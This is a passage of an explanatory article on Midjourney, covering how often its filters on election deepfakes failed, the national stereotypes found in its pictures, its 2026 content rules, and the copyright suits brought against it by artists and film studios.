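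The scoring also penalized Midjourney for producing realistic images. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but its images often contained obvious errors, so the researchers didn't count those images as safeguard failures. A model with no safeguards could therefore have scored better than one with fairly good safeguards if its images were less realistic. Realism matters to a voter looking at a fake, so this was a reasonable way to measure the danger, but it is a less reliable guide to how hard each company was trying to prevent misuse.

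Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season* reported that Holz was considering a ban on pictures of the two candidates, although he admitted to users that "I make Trump pictures". The ban was in place by March 13, 2024. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that Associated Press journalists asked for an image of the two men shaking hands at the beach and got a warning about a banned prompt. A second attempt brought an "abuse alert". Holz called the measure temporary. He said he didn't care about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it, and he warned that people determined to make deepfakes would find other tools that did it better. Midjourney was the only maker of a leading image generator that had not joined the technology industry's voluntary pact against deceptive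 election fakes that February.

The block often failed. *AI election misinformation* (2024), published in June by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that Midjourney produced misleading pictures of Biden or Trump in 50% of attempts, down from 65% in the group's earlier test. The fall may mean little because the tests differed. Across all six American and European politicians in the June test, the rate was 40%, against 3.3% for ChatGPT. In both tests, the researchers were deliberately trying to defeat the filters, so an ordinary user would have met more refusals. But the people an election rule is meant to stop would also try to defeat the filters, and ChatGPT's result suggests that a much tighter block was possible. Both tests are now more than two years old, and Midjourney has since replaced the models it was running.

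### National stereotypes

Filters on users' requests can't do much about what a model adds to an innocent one. In July 2023 BuzzFeed published an article with 195 Midjourney pictures of Barbie dolls, each meant to represent a country. The German doll wore military-style clothing and the South Sudanese one carried a gun. BuzzFeed took the article down.

That October Rest of World, a technology news site, published a systematic test. Its journalists used five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) and adapted each to China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 pictures for every combination:

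5 subjects × 6 countries × 100 pictures = 3,000 pictures.

For "an Indian person", 99 of the 100 pictures seemed to show a man, nearly always over 60, and 92 of the subjects wore a turban or something similar. For "a Mexican person", 99 pictures included a sombrero or a similar hat. Every picture of "an American person" included a US flag, and 94 showed women. Most of the Nigerian houses in the pictures looked run-down. On a six-level scale of skin tone, the typical woman in the pictures for China, India, Indonesia and Mexico was at least two levels lighter than the typical "person".

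The journalists attributed this mainly to training data. If most captioned pictures of Indians in the data show men, the model will draw more men. That can explain a majority, but the data would have to be extraordinarily lopsided to explain 99 out of 100 by itself. Image models also exaggerate the dominant pattern and discard outliers, and Midjourney's tuning to its users' taste could plausibly make this worse. The study can't separate these causes, since Midjourney didn't answer questions about its data. Rest of World wrote its prompts in English and noted that other languages might have given different results.

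Users can often correct a stereotype by asking for something more specific, but this hasn't always worked. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* described a small 2023 study in The Lancet in which researchers asked Midjourney for a dark-skinned doctor treating a light-skinned child but kept getting colonial clichés. This was a failure to follow the prompt as well as a bias, and later versions may do better.

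### The rules in 2026

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* require all content to be "safe for work". They prohibit nudity, sexualized imagery and gore, including pictures of shootings and bombings, and any sexual content involving children. Users may depict real people, but not in ways that could harass, defame or otherwise harm them, and may not make offensive or inflammatory pictures of public figures. The guidelines also forbid disinformation, pictures for political campaigns, attempts to influence an election and misleading people about where a picture came from. The *Midjourney Community Guidelines* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, showed the main rules in force in September 2026 and had recorded no changes by October 21.

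Midjourney automatically blocks some prompts and uploaded pictures, and users can report what gets through. Moderators can then warn, temporarily suspend or ban the user responsible. The rules cover private pictures and direct messages to the bot as well as public work. They are strictest for the editor, which can alter a photograph of a real person. Even trying to break the rules there can get a user banned without a refund.

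The guidelines don't list the blocked terms, and they warn that a prompt the filter accepts may still break the rules. Users must therefore judge whether a caricature of a president is satire or an "inflammatory" picture of a public figure, and a moderator may disagree. The company says that it takes feedback seriously but that its decision-making "is not a democracy". It also prohibits automated use, with rare exceptions, so a researcher repeating Rest of World's study within the rules would have to enter 750 prompts by hand, each producing four pictures.

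## Copyright: who owns the images, and the suits against Midjourney

A picture can follow all of Midjourney's rules and still have no copyright owner, or infringe someone else's copyright. Whether the user owns the picture, whether Midjourney could lawfully train on protected works, and whether the picture copies one of those works are separate legal questions. For example, a user might own no copyright in a picture of Darth Vader that infringes Disney's rights, and a court could find the training lawful but the picture unlawful.

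### Whether 624 prompts make an author

Jason Allen, the State Fair winner, brought *Allen v. Perlmutter* in a Colorado federal court in 2024, after the US Copyright Office refused to register his picture. The Office was willing to consider his Photoshop changes if he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney generated, but he declined. Allen argues that writing and revising 624 prompts made him the author of the whole image.

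His best precedent is an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though a camera had formed the image. The Office stood by its refusal in its reply of January 2026. It has long held that a prompt is more like a client's instructions to an artist, because the user supplies ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the machine determines how they are expressed.

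The number of prompts helps Allen less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. His claim depends on how far his choices determined what is in the picture. Diffusion models start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce quite different pictures, and Allen mostly chose among finished ones. A landscape photographer's choice of lens, frame and moment fixes much of what the viewer sees, even though, as Allen could point out, the photographer doesn't control the clouds either. A user who redraws parts of a picture by hand has a stronger claim, at least to those parts.

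If Allen loses, he can still sell prints. He just couldn't use copyright to stop other people from selling them too.

### The artists' class action

*Andersen v. Stability AI* began in January 2023, when Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt on behalf of artists whose work had been used as training data. Their main claim is direct infringement, which means copying, displaying or distributing a protected work oneself without permission or a legal excuse.

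In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed the complaint against Midjourney and DeviantArt, calling it "defective in numerous aspects", as Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action* reported. He let only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had used her works for training proceed, but he allowed the artists to refile if they explained what each company had done. In November they filed an amended complaint in the same case, though it is sometimes described as a second suit. It added the AI company Runway as a defendant and seven more artists as plaintiffs.

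In the new version, the artists said more about Midjourney. They alleged that the company had trained its first model on a dataset called LAION-400M and its V5.2 model on LAION-5B, which covers about five billion images from the web. LAION-5B contains only the images' web addresses, so anyone training on it must first download copies of the images.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the copyright claims against Midjourney proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation, so the artists had not yet proved anything. Midjourney wanted them to identify each registered work it had trained on, but Orrick thought that was too much to ask given the size of the datasets. He permanently dismissed a claim about the removal of signatures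 and other ownership information because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to their work.

The artists also argue that Stable Diffusion, which they say Midjourney built into its product, is itself a copy of their pictures. They quote a remark by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. If that file had to cover all five billion images in LAION-5B, each would get:

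2 billion bytes ÷ 5 billion images = 0.4 bytes per image.

That is less than it takes to store a single letter of text, so the file can't hold usable copies of all the training images. It could still hold recognizable copies of some, because an image that appears thousands of times in the data shapes the model far more than one that appears once. Orrick allowed the theory to go forward and wrote that storing a work in mathematical form was no obstacle at that stage. But a working illustrator will probably find the theory harder to prove than the owner of a famous character will.

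Five of the artists have separate claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Holz had posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord and promoted it as a list of styles Midjourney could produce. The five say that using their names falsely implied their endorsement, and that Midjourney profits by imitating their trade dress, meaning the distinctive look of their work. These claims matter because copyright protects particular works, not an artist's general style. Orrick put off deciding whether consumers would be confused until a later stage, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

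Midjourney replied that the 4,700 artists' names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering, and that listing them doesn't imply endorsement. The point about endorsement seems right, since few customers would think that so many artists had endorsed the product. The artists have a better example in Midjourney's online showcase, where they say the company published users' pictures in connection with the artists' names.

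PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick set the next major hearing for September 29, 2027, in an order dated September 28, 2026. He will consider whether the artists can represent everyone in their position and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He set no trial date but wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays.

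In July 2026 the car-photography company EVOX brought a similar suit over at least 100,000 pictures. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* lists the defendants as Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, not Midjourney.

### From a prompt to Spider-Man

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on June 11, 2025, and Warner Bros. followed on September 4. In November, Judge John Kronstadt combined the cases for all purposes, including trial, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025). Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers had concentrated on training, but the studios put more weight on the models' output. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), this shift would change both the obstacles and the ways to win.

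Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "Superhero fight scene", for which Midjourney returned a picture with Spider-Man in it. The studios describe the character as wearing a red and blue suit with web markings and spider-like eyes, none of which the prompt mentioned. The model must have learned this combination in training, presumably because many of the pictures paired with the word "superhero" showed Marvel characters. The word then made the model more likely to produce one of them as it removed the noise. The studios argue that Midjourney directly infringed Disney's copyright by making the picture, displaying it and offering it for download.

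Most of the studios' other prompts name the character, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", which makes it easier for Midjourney to blame the user. The studios therefore also rely on tests of V6 by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from the single word "screencap". Because all these examples were picked to make a point, they prove that Midjourney could produce the characters without a prompt asking for them, but not how often it did.

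Naraghi reports in *Major Studios Strike Back* that the studios want damages, Midjourney's profits and an injunction halting its image and video services until it has proper copyright protections. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringes, so these damages would depend on the number of films and programmes involved rather than the number of images Midjourney produced.

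Midjourney already blocks nudity and violence, and the studios argue that it could also block their characters, by refusing prompts or checking finished pictures. They have some evidence that this is practical. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios said that Midjourney refused to animate some pictures of their characters after launching its video model, then dropped the restriction about two months later. But a ban on characters' names would not have caught the prompt "Superhero fight scene". An effective filter would have to examine the pictures and sometimes distinguish a copy from a parody.

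Midjourney says that users make the pictures, that most of the more than one billion they have made are unrelated to the studios, and that many of the rest are commentary or non-commercial fan art. It also says the studios never used its takedown procedure, in which a copyright owner identifies specific pictures for removal. That procedure is reasonable for pictures in a public gallery, but it does little about new ones, which the model can make in seconds. The studios had written to Midjourney before suing. They say Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, but never answered Universal.

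### Fair use and the training data

Midjourney's main defence of its training is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the material.

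In its joint report with Disney and Universal, Midjourney said its models had to learn how language relates to images from billions of publicly available pictures, and that users then make new pictures. On this view, training teaches the model concepts and doesn't republish anyone's work. The company also said no market existed for licensing the data it needed.

Two of the fair use factors seem to weigh against Midjourney, because films are highly creative works and training normally uses whole images. The defence therefore depends mostly on purpose and market harm, and the model's outputs affect both, even for the claim about training. A model that almost never reproduces a character looks like something that has learned from pictures, while one that offers Spider-Man to anyone who wants a superhero looks more like a substitute for licensed merchandise, or what the studios call a "virtual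 vending machine".

The market argument also has a weakness. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI for use in Sora videos, according to the case timeline on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The agreement shows that an AI company was willing to pay for famous characters in its output, but not that anyone could have licensed billions of ordinary web images for training.

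Other courts have given Midjourney some encouragement, though in cases about text. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed two California rulings that favoured AI developers. In one, the judge found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not. In the other, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence presented, while suggesting that such training would usually be unlawful. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). None of these decisions binds the judges in Midjourney's cases.

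The Anthropic ruling suggests that how Midjourney got its pictures could matter as much as what it did with them. The studios allege that it used web crawlers, video downloaders and "streamrippers", but they based this partly on inference, before seeing the data. Midjourney has described its sources only in general terms. The studios quote Holz's 2022 interview with The Verge as an admission that the company "grabs everything they can, they dump it in a huge file". Holz was talking about AI developers in general, though he said Midjourney's data came from much the same place as everyone else's. His remarks to Forbes that September were more damaging. Asked whether the company had sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright, he said no, and said there was no real way to collect a hundred million images and know where they came from.

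### What the Cox decision threatens

In case the court decides that users make the pictures, the studios also accuse Midjourney of contributory infringement, which is legal responsibility for infringement that someone else commits. The Supreme Court made that harder to prove in March 2026 with *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that such knowledge was not enough to make a provider liable.

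In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that a service provider isn't liable merely because some users use the service to infringe (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios answered that Cox still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). One fact in their complaint could help them show that Midjourney did this: its public Explore page displayed pictures of their characters along with the prompts that produced them. Midjourney replied that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, and that the studios were blaming it for what other people did (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

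Early rulings in other cases are divided. OpenAI had already succeeded with a similar argument, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*. But a court refused to dismiss a contributory infringement claim against NVIDIA, whose toolkit for building language models allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained copyrighted books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explained that the case came to depend on those scripts, not on the toolkit as a whole. The studios would do well to make a similar argument about the Explore page.

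Cox concerns when a company is liable for its customers' infringement, so it doesn't affect the direct claims. Midjourney copied pictures for training without any customer's involvement, and the claim that it makes and displays the characters is also about its own conduct. The studios also plead vicarious infringement, which depends on whether Midjourney profited from infringement it had the power to stop. The July motion doesn't target that claim.

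Cox could still hurt the studios if Midjourney persuades the court that the person who types the prompt does the copying. That would weaken the studios' direct infringement claim over users' pictures, and they would then have to rely heavily on the contributory claim.

Disney and Universal sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder and lost in 1984, when the Supreme Court sided with Sony because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares that dispute with the studios' case against Midjourney, which says its service also has substantial lawful uses. The Betamax, however, came without any films. Judge Orrick drew a similar distinction in the artists' case in 2024, when he noted the allegation that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted works, but he wrote that before *Cox*.

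A later ruling is a good sign for the studios. In May 2026, two months after Cox, the federal court hearing the Midjourney case let both direct and secondary claims proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo AI video generator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

### The evidence each side wants

Midjourney says the studios' employees and contractors use its product, and that the studios can't benefit from a technology while calling it unlawful. It asked for records of the studios' AI use. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ordered the studios to hand over some data but found the broader requests irrelevant or covered by protections for lawyers' work. Midjourney kept seeking the records, and by July 23 the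 two sides had finished their written arguments over a review of the ruling, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

Richlin's limits seem sensible for most of what Midjourney wanted. A Disney artist who sketched a costume with Midjourney might embarrass the studio, but the sketch wouldn't help a judge decide whether the training was fair. Evidence that a studio had trained its own model on unlicensed pictures would be more useful, because it would support Midjourney's claim that there was no practical way to license them.

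The studios have had more success with their own requests. On September 29, 2026, Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train V4 through V8 and its video model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data must include captions, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out. The studios can then search the data for their films, instead of inferring from a generated picture of Spider-Man that the films were used. The data may also show whether the model learned Spider-Man from films, posters or fan art.

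The court had given the parties until August 19, 2026, to try private mediation. In mid-October PayAuthors described the Cox motion as still pending. The timeline at Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists no settlement, and its latest entry is the agreement on training data. In October 2025 the studios had proposed a deadline of December 21, 2026, for filing all motions, and Midjourney had proposed March 29, 2027, so neither side was expecting a decision on fair use before 2027.
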